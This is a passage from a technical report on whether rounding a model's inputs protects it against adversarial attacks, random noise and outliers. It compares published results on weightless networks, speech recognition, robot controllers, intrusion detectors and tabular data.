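Their example has two input values, 0.34 and 0.74, each with thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With a budget of 0.07, the first value can range from 0.27 to 0.41, which includes only the threshold at 0.4. The second can range from 0.67 to 0.81, which includes only the threshold at 0.8. The exposure is therefore 2, and at most two bits of the thermometer code can change. With a budget of 0.05, neither range includes a threshold and the exposure is 0. No perturbation within that budget can change the code, so none can change the answer of any model that receives it.

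An exposure above zero is only an upper limit on the number of bits that can change. For example, a value of 0.5 with a budget of 0.12 has two thresholds within reach, at 0.4 and 0.6, but the attacker cannot push the value below 0.4 and above 0.6 at the same time. Even when the code changes, the model's answer may stay the same.

Coutinho and colleagues turn the count into a stronger certificate for weightless neural networks, which store patterns of bits in memory tables instead of learning numerical weights. Such a network divides the input code into groups of bits and gives each class one point for every group whose pattern appeared in that class's training examples. It then predicts the class with the most points. Changing one group can take a point from the leading class and give one to a rival, which narrows the lead by two. If the attacker can affect at most q groups and the lead is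 more than 2q points, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction. The proof covers the simplest version of these networks, in which each pattern has its own place in memory.

The effect of a perturbation depends on where the thresholds are as well as how many there are. Some weightless networks place them according to the training data, close together where values are common. In an example from Coutinho and colleagues, an input value has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so this method puts its four thresholds between about 0.758 and 0.842. Raising the value from 0.75 to 0.85 then changes the code from 0000 to 1111. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the same change flips only one bit. Coutinho and colleagues test how much this affects accuracy under random noise and deliberate attacks.

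### How many pixels can an attacker push across?

Each of the k − 1 thresholds has a window of width 2ε around it, because a perturbation can push a value across from up to ε on either side. If pixel values are spread evenly and the windows do not overlap, a share 2ε(k − 1) of the pixels can cross a threshold. The table gives this share, also the author's own calculation, for the common budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale.

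| Levels | Share of pixels that can cross | Size of the jump in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 255 |
| 4 | 19% | 85 |
| 8 | 44% | 36 |
| 16 | 94% | 17 |
| 32 | 100% | 8 |

Using fewer levels protects more pixels, but each pixel that crosses a rounding threshold changes by more. At 32 levels, the jump is about as large as the perturbation budget, so the quantizer hardly limits the attacker. At four levels, four pixels in five stay the same, but the attacker can change each of the others by a third of the range from black to white.

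In every row from two to 16 levels, multiplying the share by the jump gives an average change of 16 grey levels per pixel, which is twice the budget. However, the attacker can't choose the direction of each jump, because a pixel just below a threshold can jump up but not down. If the attack needs each pixel to move in a particular direction, only half of the crossings are useful and the average falls to 8.

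Pixel values in real images can be far from evenly spread. On MNIST, where most pixels are pure black, Coutinho and colleagues found that a perturbation of up to 0.15 could push only 2.9% of pixels across a single threshold at 0.5, compared with 30% if the values were evenly spread.

### When the rounding happens inside the network

Rounding a network's activations raises a further problem because the perturbation may have grown by the time it reaches the quantizer. *Defensive Quantization* found in 2019 that activation rounding made an image classifier easier to attack. This puzzled its authors because researchers then considered input rounding an effective defence.

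To find the cause, they attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images at budgets from 1 to 8 on the 0–255 scale and compared the first layer's activations for the clean and attacked versions. They then rounded both sets of activations to eight levels and compared them again. Rounding brought the two sets closer together at small budgets but pushed them further apart above a budget of about 3. The activations are probably not evenly spread, which may explain why rounding helped at small budgets, where the average-case calculation would predict no improvement. The networks in the paper turn every negative activation into zero, which is one of the levels, so many activations probably lie at or near that level.

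The paper also measured the difference between clean and attacked images, relative to the size of the activations, at successive layers of another network. This difference grew with depth, and it grew faster when the activations had fewer bits. A perturbation that is small enough for rounding to absorb in the early layers can thus become large enough for rounding to magnify in the deeper ones. This build-up doesn't affect an input quantizer, which acts only once, before the first layer. But if a perturbation gets through the quantizer, later layers can enlarge the resulting jump as they would any other change.

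*Defensive Quantization* proposed limiting the growth through the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so 16 layers that each stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.5 could together stretch them by a factor of more than 600. The paper added a training penalty that pushes each layer's constant towards 1. With the strongest penalty in its main comparison, accuracy under attack rose from 39.3% to 49.1% at full precision and reached 49.8% to 51.8% with quantized activations. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, and quantization added at most 2.7 percentage points. The penalty cannot limit the quantizer itself, which has no finite Lipschitz constant because an arbitrarily small change in its input can make its output jump by a full step.

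Later work has confirmed that perturbations can grow with depth, even without quantization. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) proves that sensitivity to the input can grow exponentially with depth as a side effect of batch normalization, a standard step that rescales a layer's values using their average and spread across a batch of inputs. The networks in *Defensive Quantization* also used batch normalization.

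It is less clear whether quantized activations make a network more vulnerable overall. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) pointed out that the evidence against ordinary activation quantization came from a one-step attack by an attacker with full access to the model. The paper used five attacks, two of which need no gradients, and concluded that quantization gives no robust protection and that rounding activations can cause severe gradient masking.

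*Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) traces the conflicting results to whether researchers used a method such as adversarial training, and at which stage of quantization. In the paper's own experiments, the perturbation budget also mattered. For a small CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, rounding activations to two bits raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack by about 33 percentage points at a budget of 1 on the 0–255 scale. At a budget of 8, accuracy was practically zero with or without quantization. With adversarial training both before and during quantization, accuracy at a budget of 8 was 46.3% at full precision and 48.5% with four-bit weights and activations. The near-zero results suggest that the 39.3% and 19.0% in *Defensive Quantization*, which came from a one-step attack at the same budget, reflect the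 choice of attack more than true robust accuracy, although the networks were different.

Other studies also found that the effect depends on the size of the perturbation. *David and Goliath* (2024) reports that quantization can remove small perturbations and amplify larger ones, though the result varied with the model and the attack. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) cites one study in which robustness did not rise or fall steadily with the number of bits, and another suggesting that quantization makes little difference at a certain attack strength. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes work in which eight-bit networks resisted some attacks better than full-precision ones, but cautions that the researchers applied existing attacks without considering hardware-specific weaknesses.

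At eight bits, the effect may be negligible. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) tested networks that identify imagined movements from brain signals. Under a 20-step PGD attack with five random starts, one network scored 22.8% at full precision and 22.6% after eight-bit quantization, and a second scored 42.4% and 42.1%. Adversarial examples made for either version of the first network worked almost as well on the other, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the similar scores. The jumps between levels are small at eight bits, so these results do not show what happens with the two to eight levels that proponents of coarse inputs often use.

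## Does it help against random noise, and does that predict survival under attack?

Rounding inputs to eight bits makes little difference, so any protection against noise must come from coarser quantization. Researchers have tested this on simulated robots, recorded speech and handwritten digits. The results depend heavily on where the quantization thresholds are set, and many of the experiments also changed things other than the input.

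### Controllers with noisy sensors

In *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) trained small neural networks to control five simulated robots, including a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. Each network receives readings of the robot's state, outputs movement commands, and learns by trial and error to maximize its reward. To fit the networks onto cheap, low-power chips, they looked for the smallest and most coarsely quantized network whose average reward stayed within one standard deviation of the full-precision average.

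They then tested these networks by adding Gaussian noise to the readings. They first rescaled each reading so that it normally varied with a standard deviation of about 1, then added noise with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.5. For each robot and noise level, they averaged the reward over ten trained networks with ten runs each. At the higher noise levels, the quantized networks matched or beat the full-precision ones on all five robots.

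This result doesn't isolate the effect of input quantization. The quantized networks also had weights and activations of only two or three bits, and four of the five were narrower than the full-precision networks. Input precision varied too, from three bits for Walker2d and Ant to eight bits for HalfCheetah. If the levels cover three standard deviations on either side of the mean, three-bit levels are 0.75 apart, which is wide enough to absorb much of the noise. Eight-bit levels are about 0.02 apart, while even the weakest noise tested had a standard deviation of 0.1. Input rounding could therefore have helped for Walker2d, but it can hardly have filtered the noise for HalfCheetah.

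Kresse and Lampert offer two explanations, both about training. One is that similar states usually round to the same level but sometimes fall on opposite sides of a threshold, so the network has to learn to act consistently across the jump between levels. The other is that rounding makes training updates noisier, which discourages the network from relying on fine detail. They did not test either explanation separately.

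*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) gives some indirect support to the second explanation. It studied image classifiers with noise inside the computation instead of on the input. Quantization gave modest protection, and on one small network eight bits protected better than four. Training with added noise helped far more, and quantization brought no further gain for networks trained this way. If the same holds for controllers, a full-precision network trained on noisy readings might do as well as the quantized ones.

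Kresse and Lampert varied the input precision alone and kept everything else at eight bits, but they tested this only without noise. For HalfCheetah, reward fell as the input became coarser. When a fully quantized network could not match full precision, the input precision was generally the limiting factor. They attribute this to the network's inability to tell similar sensor readings apart.

### Speech in noise

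An older study of speech recognition provides a cleaner comparison. In *Histogram-Based Quantization for Robust and/or Distributed Speech Recognition*, Wan and Lee (2008) studied a system in which a phone measures features of the sound, rounds them to save bandwidth and sends them to a server that recognizes the words. They trained the recognizer on clean recordings of spoken digits and tested it with background noise from places such as restaurants, streets and airports. The signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 20 decibels, where the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, to 0 decibels, where their power is equal.

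| Treatment of the speech features | Average accuracy in noise |
|---|---|
| No rounding | 61.1% |
| Fixed codebook | 49.4% |
| Equalization, then a fixed codebook | 75.5% |
| Thresholds that follow the last second of speech | **82.1%** |

The three rounded versions in the table all use the lowest bit rate that Wan and Lee tested. Rounding to a fixed codebook lowered accuracy by almost 12 percentage points. The codebook came from earlier recordings, and background noise moved the features away from the values the codebook covered.

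The best method sorts the values that a feature has taken over the past second and sets the level by the newest value's rank among them, instead of using fixed thresholds. If steady noise raises all the recent values by a similar amount, their order stays roughly the same, and so do the levels.

Most of the improvement comes from using ranks, and rounding adds a little more. Histogram equalization uses the same ranks over the same second but doesn't group them into levels, so comparing the two methods nearly isolates the effect of rounding. With rounding, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.1% in restaurant noise, from 76.0% to 78.4% with other people talking, and from 80.9% to 81.7% in subway noise. Wan and Lee found that rounding the ranks helped with every type of noise and at every noise level, but not on clean speech.

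A more recent result is much weaker evidence than it appears. In *Sparse Binarization for Fast Keyword Spotting*, Svirsky, Shaham and Lindenbaum (2024) built a small network that converts speech features into values close to 0 or 1, which a linear classifier uses to identify words such as "yes" and "stop". They trained this network and another of about the same size without background noise, then compared the two.

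| Speech-to-noise ratio | Near-binary network | Comparison network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| 20 dB | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| 10 dB | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| 0 dB | 76.0% | 75.7% |

Svirsky and colleagues attribute the near-binary network's better results in noise to the binary map. But that network was already 0.3 points ahead on clean speech, and its lead never reached a full point. At 0 decibels, both networks kept 79.4% of their clean accuracy. The architectures also differ, and several learned layers process the sound before anything becomes binary. A version without the binary step scored 94.7% on clean speech, but Svirsky and colleagues report no result for it in noise.

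Coarse speech features seem to work nearly as well as detailed ones, at least when there is no noise. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2021), a survey, describes experiments in which eight-bit features matched full-precision ones and two-bit features caused only an insignificant loss in performance. It concludes that much of the detail is unnecessary for picking out a few keywords.

Models can also tolerate some rounding they were not trained on. *Speaker Retrieval in the Wild* (2025) reduced recordings from 16 bits to eight without retraining the two systems that searched them for particular speakers. Performance fell by a relative 2.3% for one system and 1.6% for the other. The paper attributes the smaller drop to training data that included eight-bit telephone speech, but the two systems also differ in other ways.

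Some modern systems convert speech into a sequence of tokens, each standing for one entry in a learned codebook, and feed the tokens to a language model. *StableToken* (2025) found that noise too faint to hear could drastically change the tokens, since a value near a boundary can jump across it, just as a pixel near a threshold can.

*DC-Spin* (2024) measured how much noise changes speech tokens by counting the edits needed to turn the tokens for noisy speech back into those for clean speech. A codebook from ordinary clustering needed about 51 edits per 100 tokens, while the best specially trained tokenizer needed 13.5. *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* (2026) reports that its tokenizer had about half as many changes as the others tested. These codebooks round features inside a network instead of the raw sound. Still, the wide range of results shows that rounding alone does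 not make a representation stable in noise.

### Corrupted photographs

The obvious tests for images are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to standard photographs at five levels of severity. No published experiment on either benchmark appears to change only the bit depth of the input, with or without retraining. The closest results involve other kinds of processing.

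*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), which introduced ImageNet-C, tried cleaning each image before classification with a filter that estimated the noise and was supposed to leave clean images almost untouched. The filter helped with noise, but it also slightly smoothed images that had other defects, which cancelled the benefit. Rounding and smoothing discard different details, so rounding may not have the same effect. But the result shows that a gain on Gaussian noise alone does not justify a claim about corrupted photographs in general.

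*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) uses a theory of random noise to predict how few bits an image can have before a classifier changes its answer, and compares the predictions with the results of an exhaustive search. In one example, the classifier still gives the right answer with three bits, even though the image is visibly distorted. The rounding includes dithering, which makes the rounding error behave more like random noise. The experiment shows that a classifier can tolerate the error that rounding adds, but it doesn't show that rounding protects the classifier from other disturbances.

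*RobustMQ* (2023), which studied quantizing the model instead of the input, found that image classifiers with fewer bits for their weights and activations resisted adversarial attacks better but did worse on natural corruptions. Testing these classifiers on only one kind of disturbance would have been misleading about the other.

### Why noise and attacks can give different answers

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives good reason to expect some connection between noise and attacks. It argues that if a classifier makes mistakes on some noisy versions of an image, it must also make mistakes on images close to the clean one, where an attacker can find them.

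The simplest case is a classifier that changes its answer when an image crosses a flat boundary. Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel causes an error 1% of the time. The noise moves the image towards the boundary by a random amount that also has standard deviation σ, so the boundary must be 2.33σ away. But in an image with 784 pixels, the noise has a length of about σ√784 = 28σ. Most of it moves the image parallel to the boundary, which doesn't change the answer. An attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary needs a perturbation only about one twelfth as long as the noise.

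In this case, better accuracy under noise indicates better resistance to attack, because both depend on the distance to the decision boundary. Rounding can break that connection. Random noise mostly makes small changes to every pixel, which a coarse quantizer can remove. An attacker can concentrate the same total change in fewer pixels and push each of them across a rounding threshold.

Even without rounding, the model that does best on corrupted images may not do best under attack. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with perturbation budgets from 1 to 12 on the 0–255 scale. On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-18 averaged 66.0% accuracy with no adversarial training, 82.0% with a training budget of 2, and 75.5% with a budget of 8. Against PGD attacks, the best model was generally one trained with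 a budget slightly larger than the attacker's. The model with the best corruption score would therefore have been the wrong choice against an attack with a budget of 8.

### The same digits under random noise and a deliberate search

Coutinho and colleagues compared random noise with a deliberate attack on the same quantized model. Their main model, DictWiSARD, is a weightless network of the simple kind described earlier. It classifies MNIST digits encoded with a thermometer code that has evenly spaced thresholds. Each class has 50 memory tables, and each table checks a fixed selection of 48 bits from the code. Flipping one of those bits changes the pattern the table checks, which can take a point from the correct class or give one to a wrong class.

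With four bits per pixel, DictWiSARD classified 94.80% of clean test images correctly. When Coutinho and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 0.1, it scored 94.71%. With random noise of ℓ2 length 3, it scored 93.84%, which is 98.99% of its clean accuracy.

The next test was a deliberate attack with the same ℓ2 budget of 3. The attack uses simulated annealing, a search method that needs the model's class scores but no gradients. At each step it picks a random pixel, moves it just across a neighbouring threshold and checks how far the correct class's score is still ahead. It keeps any change that narrows this lead. To avoid getting stuck, it also keeps some changes that widen the lead, but it does so less often as the search goes on. It stops when the model gives a wrong answer or after 5,000 steps.

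This search succeeded on 90.0% of the first 200 test images, including some the model already got wrong, and on 89.6% of those it initially classified correctly. Accuracy was therefore about 10% under attack, compared with about 94% under random noise of the same maximum length, so accuracy under noise did not predict accuracy under attack in this test.

The number of bits strongly affected the attack's success rate but hardly affected clean accuracy, which stayed between 94.5% and 95.0%. The table below lists the success rates and the author's estimate of the number of black pixels whose code changes. The estimate covers only black pixels because they make up 81% of the pixels in the test set.

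| Bits per pixel | Lowest threshold | Black pixels that random noise pushes across | Black pixels an attacker can push across | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | almost none | 36 | 62.0% |
| 2 | 0.33 | fewer than 1 | 81 | 75.5% |
| 4 | 0.20 | about 20 | 225 | 90.0% |
| 6 | 0.14 | about 58 | 441 | 95.0% |

Random noise of length 3 changes each of the 784 pixels by an amount with a standard deviation of 3/28, or about 0.11. With four bits, a black pixel has to rise by 0.2 to reach the lowest threshold, and the noise raises about 3% of black pixels that far. An attacker limited to the same length can move 225 pixels by 0.2 each, because 225 × 0.2² = 3² = 9. The attacker can also choose the pixels that hurt the correct class most, whereas random flips tend to lower the scores of all classes and often leave the correct one ahead.

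These experiments are good evidence that coarser inputs helped this model, because Coutinho and colleagues changed the encoding and kept the architecture the same. With 200 images, chance could shift each rate by a few points, but not enough to explain a rise from 62% to 95%. However, even the finest encoding had only seven levels, and there is no full-precision version to compare against because a weightless network cannot run on unrounded pixels.

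Even the best result is poor. With one bit per pixel, at most 38% of the images survived, and a better search might lower that figure. This attack was somewhat limited because moving a pixel back to its original level did not restore the budget already used on it.

### What the certificate can guarantee

A certificate could show how many images keep their classification under any attack. The certificate described earlier holds if the winning class leads by more than 2q points, where q is the number of tables that read at least one bit the attacker can change. For example, suppose a digit scores 40 points for "3" and 25 for "8", and no other class scores above 25. The lead is 15, so the digit is safe if the attacker can affect up to seven tables, which could shrink the lead by at most 14. With eight tables, the lead could shrink by 16, and the certificate no longer applies.

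Coutinho and colleagues use this reasoning to explain their results but do not report how many test images it certifies. For DictWiSARD, the number is probably small. With only 50 tables, no class can lead by more than 50 points, so an image can be certified only if the attacker can affect fewer than 25 tables. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 and four bits per pixel, the attacker can change the codes of about 10% of pixels, or roughly 81 per image. If the tables read randomly selected bits, around 36 of the 50 could be affected (this report's estimate). A typical digit would then have no certificate, however large the top class's lead.

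Using one bit per pixel doesn't solve the problem. Only 2.9% of pixels can then change, but the code has 784 bits, so the tables read each bit about three times on average. By the same estimate, about 38 of the 50 tables are affected. Digits without a certificate may still be robust.

### Why transferred attacks succeeded less often

Coutinho and colleagues also tried gradient-based attacks. A weightless network has no gradients, so they used those of a substitute model, an ordinary neural network they had trained to imitate DictWiSARD's outputs. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15, they ran the fast gradient sign method and three multi-step attacks: PGD, the basic iterative method, and a version of the basic iterative method with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next.

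The attacks fooled the imitation on 89% to 95% of the images that DictWiSARD classified correctly. The table gives the share of those successful examples that also fooled DictWiSARD.

| Bits per pixel | Fast gradient sign | Basic iterative | Iterative with momentum | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 8.7% | 7.4% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 13.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| 4 | 21.2% | 31.0% | 25.5% | 17.1% |
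| 6 | 23.6% | 35.7% | 39.7% | 30.8% |

The rates are low partly because the budget was often too small for a pixel to reach any threshold. A black pixel can rise to at most 0.15, while the lowest threshold is 0.2 with four bits and higher with fewer. Black pixels can change their code only at six bits, where the lowest threshold is about 0.143. The share of all pixels that can change is 6.1% at two bits, 10.3% at four and 100% at six.

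The budget cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the examples failed even at six bits, where every pixel could change. The imitation responds smoothly to brightness, so its gradients do not show which pixels are close to a threshold or which tables would lose a match. The annealing search is designed to move pixels across thresholds, and it checks the real model after every step. The two experiments also used different budgets, and an ℓ2 budget of 3 allows a few pixels to change by much more than 0.15, so the type of attack alone does not explain the difference between 95% and 40%.

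Ordinary neural networks with coarse inputs show a similar pattern. *TREND* (2020) found that adversarial examples made for other CIFAR-10 networks rarely transferred to networks with one-bit or two-bit inputs. Rounding inputs to one bit improved accuracy under attack by about nine percentage points over full precision. As with DictWiSARD, attacks designed specifically for these networks may still succeed despite the low transfer rate.

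*Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* shows how much the measured gain from rounding can depend on whether the attack accounts for it, although it tested a single network and rounded the first layer's output instead of the input. The network, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, classified 36.2% of images correctly under a PGD attack with a budget of 8. With rounding added, it scored 40.6% against attacks made for the unrounded network, but 37.4% when the attack took the rounding into account, a loss of almost three quarters of the apparent gain.

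### Where the thresholds are

Badly placed thresholds can make a quantized model collapse even under random noise. BTHOWeN, another weightless network that Coutinho and colleagues tested, normally uses the data-driven thresholds described earlier, which it sets separately for each pixel by assuming that the pixel's training values follow a Gaussian distribution. The researchers compared these with evenly spaced thresholds, using six bits per pixel and keeping everything else the same.

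| Test images | Gaussian thresholds | Evenly spaced thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | **95.20%** | 94.16% |
| Random ℓ∞ noise of 0.1 | 10.12% | **94.33%** |
| Random ℓ2 noise of length 3 | 13.14% | **91.88%** |

With Gaussian thresholds, the model was slightly more accurate on clean images but did no better than guessing on noisy ones. In a sample of 100 images, the ℓ∞ noise flipped an average of 613 of the 4,704 bits per image with Gaussian thresholds, but only 52 with evenly spaced ones. A pixel near the edge of an MNIST image is almost always black, so its Gaussian thresholds probably all lie close to 0. A slight increase in brightness can then flip all six of the pixel's bits.

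Evenly spaced thresholds did so well partly because the noise was small. With six bits, the lowest threshold is at about 0.143, so noise of 0.1 cannot change the code of any black pixel. Random noise of 0.15 would push about half of the black pixels, more than 300 in a typical image, over that threshold. Coutinho and colleagues did not test random noise that strong on the digits, so the 94% may not hold under slightly stronger noise.

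These results are consistent with Wan and Lee's. Their best method also chose thresholds from the data, but those thresholds adjusted to the noisy signal, while BTHOWeN's were fixed using clean training images. Wan and Lee's fixed codebook, which also came from earlier data, did worse in noise than no rounding, too.

### Missed intrusions behind a high accuracy

Coutinho and colleagues also tested weightless networks that detect malicious network traffic, using three public datasets (Bot-IoT, CICIDS and UNSW-NB15). Each record describes a network connection as a list of numbers scaled between 0 and 1. They applied two kinds of random noise, one with an ℓ∞ size of 0.3 and the other with an ℓ2 length of 3. They also applied a one-step gradient attack transferred from an ordinary neural network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The table shows the standard weightless network's averages over the three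 datasets.

| Perturbation | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Malicious traffic classified as normal | Normal traffic classified as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred attack | **35.9** | **48%** | 55% |
| Random ℓ2 noise | 27.0 | 32% | **61%** |
| Random ℓ∞ noise | 24.5 | 32% | 56% |

Random noise did far more damage on the traffic data than to DictWiSARD on MNIST. The ℓ∞ noise was three times as large, and ℓ2 noise of length 3 changes each value more when a record has fewer values. With 80 features, for instance, it would change each one by about 0.34, compared with 0.11 for an MNIST pixel. The difference between the damage from noise and from the attack is smaller than on MNIST, but the attack was also weaker. Coutinho and colleagues did not report running the annealing search on the traffic data.

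Evenly spaced thresholds again helped much more against random noise than against the transferred attack. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and around 0 for guessing, even when one class is much more common than the other. For the standard network under ℓ∞ noise, the coefficient was 0.230 with evenly spaced thresholds and 0.035 with Gaussian ones. Under the transferred attack, the figures were 0.011 and −0.053, so the detector was close to guessing with either encoding.

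Accuracy can hide this kind of failure when malicious records are rare. In the CICIDS test that only separates normal from malicious traffic, the standard network's average accuracy after perturbation was 84%, but it passed 85% of malicious records as normal. Those missed records were at most the 16% of the data that the network got wrong, so malicious records made up at most about 19% of the data. A detector that labelled everything normal would have been right at least 81% of the time.

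In another CICIDS test, the network also had to identify the type of intrusion. After the perturbations, the average accuracy of a version with compressed memory rose by almost 18 points to 77%. Its retention would therefore be well over 100%, even though it classified 88% of malicious records as normal.

These miss rates include intrusions the detector would have missed anyway, so they do not isolate the effect of the perturbations. Because the averages also combine encodings with one to 32 bits per value, they cannot show whether coarser inputs would have made the detectors safer.

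Coutinho and colleagues warn that the altered records may not match traffic that anyone could send. Their perturbations can turn a whole-number field into a fraction, give a connection several protocols at once, or break the relationships between measurements of the same connection. They describe the experiments as stress tests of the classifier and propose that future tests change only the packet fields an attacker controls, then recalculate the other features from those fields.

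## Does it help against outliers?

An impossible value can also reach a model by accident, through a loose sensor or a typing error. Input quantization limits the harm because a quantizer can't output anything below its lowest level or above its highest. Clipping, which replaces values beyond fixed limits with the nearest limit, gives the same protection without rounding the rest. Outliers in the training data are a harder problem because they can distort the quantizer itself.

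### A wild value at test time

The heart-rate monitor from earlier reported 71, 72, 640, 71. If a linear model adds 0.02 to a patient's risk score for each beat per minute, a normal reading adds about 1.4, but the faulty 640 adds 12.8. If the readings first pass through a quantizer with levels at 40, 60, 80 and so on up to 200, the faulty reading becomes 200 and adds 4. A reading of 6,400 would also add 4, because everything above 190 falls into the last bin (the range of inputs rounded to 200).

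Robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are bad, calls this property bounded influence. The mean doesn't have it. The mean of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 is 40, but an extra value of 1,000 raises it to 200, and an extra value of 10,000 raises it to 1,700. The median rises from 40 to 45 in both cases. A quantizer T with lowest level c₁ and highest level c_k bounds the effect of a corrupted value x′ on the model's input, however large x′ is:

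|T(x′) − T(x)| ≤ c_k − c₁

Clipping to the range from c₁ to c_k satisfies the same inequality, so the rounding adds no protection. In the example, clipping at 200 also turns 640 into 200 but leaves 71 and 72 unchanged, whereas the quantizer changes both to 80. An experiment that compares binned inputs with raw ones therefore can't show that rounding helps against outliers unless it also includes clipped inputs.

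Limiting the range of input values doesn't help with photographs, because every pixel already lies between 0 and 255. Salt-and-pepper noise sets some pixels to 0 or 255, and a uniform quantizer has levels at both values, so rounding leaves these dots unchanged. Rounding can even make them stand out more. A black dot on a light grey pixel of 180 changes the raw input by 180, but a two-level quantizer rounds the clean pixel to 255, so the dot changes the quantized input by 255.

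### An outlier that moves the bins

Many quantizers take their thresholds from the training data. Equal-width bins split the range from the smallest to the largest training value evenly, while equal-frequency bins each hold the same number of training values. *Quantizing Space and Time* (2025) presents equal-frequency bins as a way to handle long-tailed data.

Suppose the training inputs are 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 1,000, where 1,000 is a typing error for 70. The model has to predict the true value, so the correct answers are 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The table shows how five treatments change the inputs. Its last row gives the largest error on the five correctly typed records when a straight line is fitted to all six by least squares.

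| Training value | Ten equal-width bins | Three equal-frequency bins | Rank | Clipping at 95 | Smooth clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | −0.95 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 30 | −0.59 |
| 40 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 40 | −0.20 |
| 50 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 50 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 95 | 2.99 |
| Largest error | 20 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

Equal-width binning erases the differences between the good values. Each bin is 98 wide, so the five good values fall in the first bin, the outlier falls in the last, and the eight in between are empty. The model can only predict the average, 40, for all five good records. Its error is about 20, no better than with the raw values. The problem continues after training, because every later input between 20 and 118 gets the same level, even if it is clean.

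Equal-frequency bins keep the values mostly separate, and their thresholds would not move if the outlier were a million instead of a thousand. Clipping works too, but the result depends on the limit, and a limit of 70 would have given a perfect fit. The limit of 95 comes from a common rule that adds 1.5 times the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) to the 75th percentile.

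The smooth version comes from *Tab-TRM* (2026), a model for pricing car insurance. It subtracts the median, rescales the result by the spread of the data to get z, and computes

z / √(1 + (z/3)²)

This hardly changes z near the median, but the output levels off just short of 3 or −3 far from the median, so an outlier of 10,000 would come out almost the same as one of 1,000. The table uses the interquartile range as the spread.

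Ranks do best here, partly because the true values happen to be evenly spaced. Ranking discards the size of the outlier without merging any values, so equal-frequency bins beat clipping in this example because they use the order of the data, and rounding the ranks into three bins only adds error.

Enough outliers can still distort equal-frequency bins. With ten bins, if more than a tenth of the training values are high outliers, they fill the top bin and start to push the next threshold up. With 100 bins, just over 1% is enough. Thresholds that follow the data can also crowd together where values are common, which made BTHOWeN collapse under slight noise.

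Another way to protect the thresholds is to deal with outliers first. *Pattern Discovery in Time Series with Byte Pair Encoding* (2021) uses the interquartile range to set them aside before computing equal-width bins. Economists often winsorize instead, replacing values beyond a chosen percentile with the value at that percentile. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains that this reduces the influence of extremes on least squares, and recommends computing the limits on the training data and reusing them on the test data. These treatments change only the inputs, so they don't help when the outlier is the value the model has to learn to predict.

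### Trees, lines and distances

Decision trees gain little from binning. A tree classifies a record through a series of tests such as "is this value above 55?", and 1,000 gives the same result as 61. In effect, a tree makes its own bins, with an open-ended one at the top, using the thresholds that best predict the target. *Tabular Numeric Stretch Transformation* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that tree-based models are unaffected by any transformation that preserves the order of the values. Binning in advance can only remove thresholds the tree might have used. With the ten equal-width bins above, no tree could separate 20 from 60.

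A linear model can gain a lot, as the straight-line fits show, because its output depends on the size of each value. So can a model that compares records by distance, such as k-nearest neighbours, which gives a new record the most common label among the k most similar training records. Users of such models usually rescale each column first so that no column dominates the distance, but an outlier can distort the rescaling. The six values above have a standard deviation of about 392, so dividing by it leaves 20 and 60 only 0.1 apart, and the column barely affects which records count as similar. *Robust Principal Component Analysis Using Statistical Estimators* (2012) describes an alternative to the standard deviation, which is the median distance from the median multiplied by 1.4826. Here it is 22, and dividing by it increases the gap between 20 and 60 to 1.8.

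*Weighted Scaling Approach for Metabolomics Data Analysis* (2022) measured how much a bad scale can reduce accuracy. It used k-nearest neighbours to compare ways of rescaling medical data on the small molecules in patients' samples. With columns scaled by their standard deviation, accuracy fell from 83.7% on clean data to 75.9% with 1% outliers and 66.6% with 3%. With columns scaled by their range, it fell from 85.3% to 75.5% and 66.1%. With 5% and 7% outliers, accuracy was about 65% for both methods. These losses leave room for a better treatment, but the paper compared only scaling methods, so its results don't show whether binning would have recovered the lost accuracy.

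### What comparisons on real tables show

Many real tables contain natural outliers. In the California Housing data, a standard dataset for practising house-price prediction, the average-occupancy column has some very large values. The scikit-learn example *Compare the effect of different scalers on data with outliers* warns that these outliers can degrade the performance of many learning algorithms.

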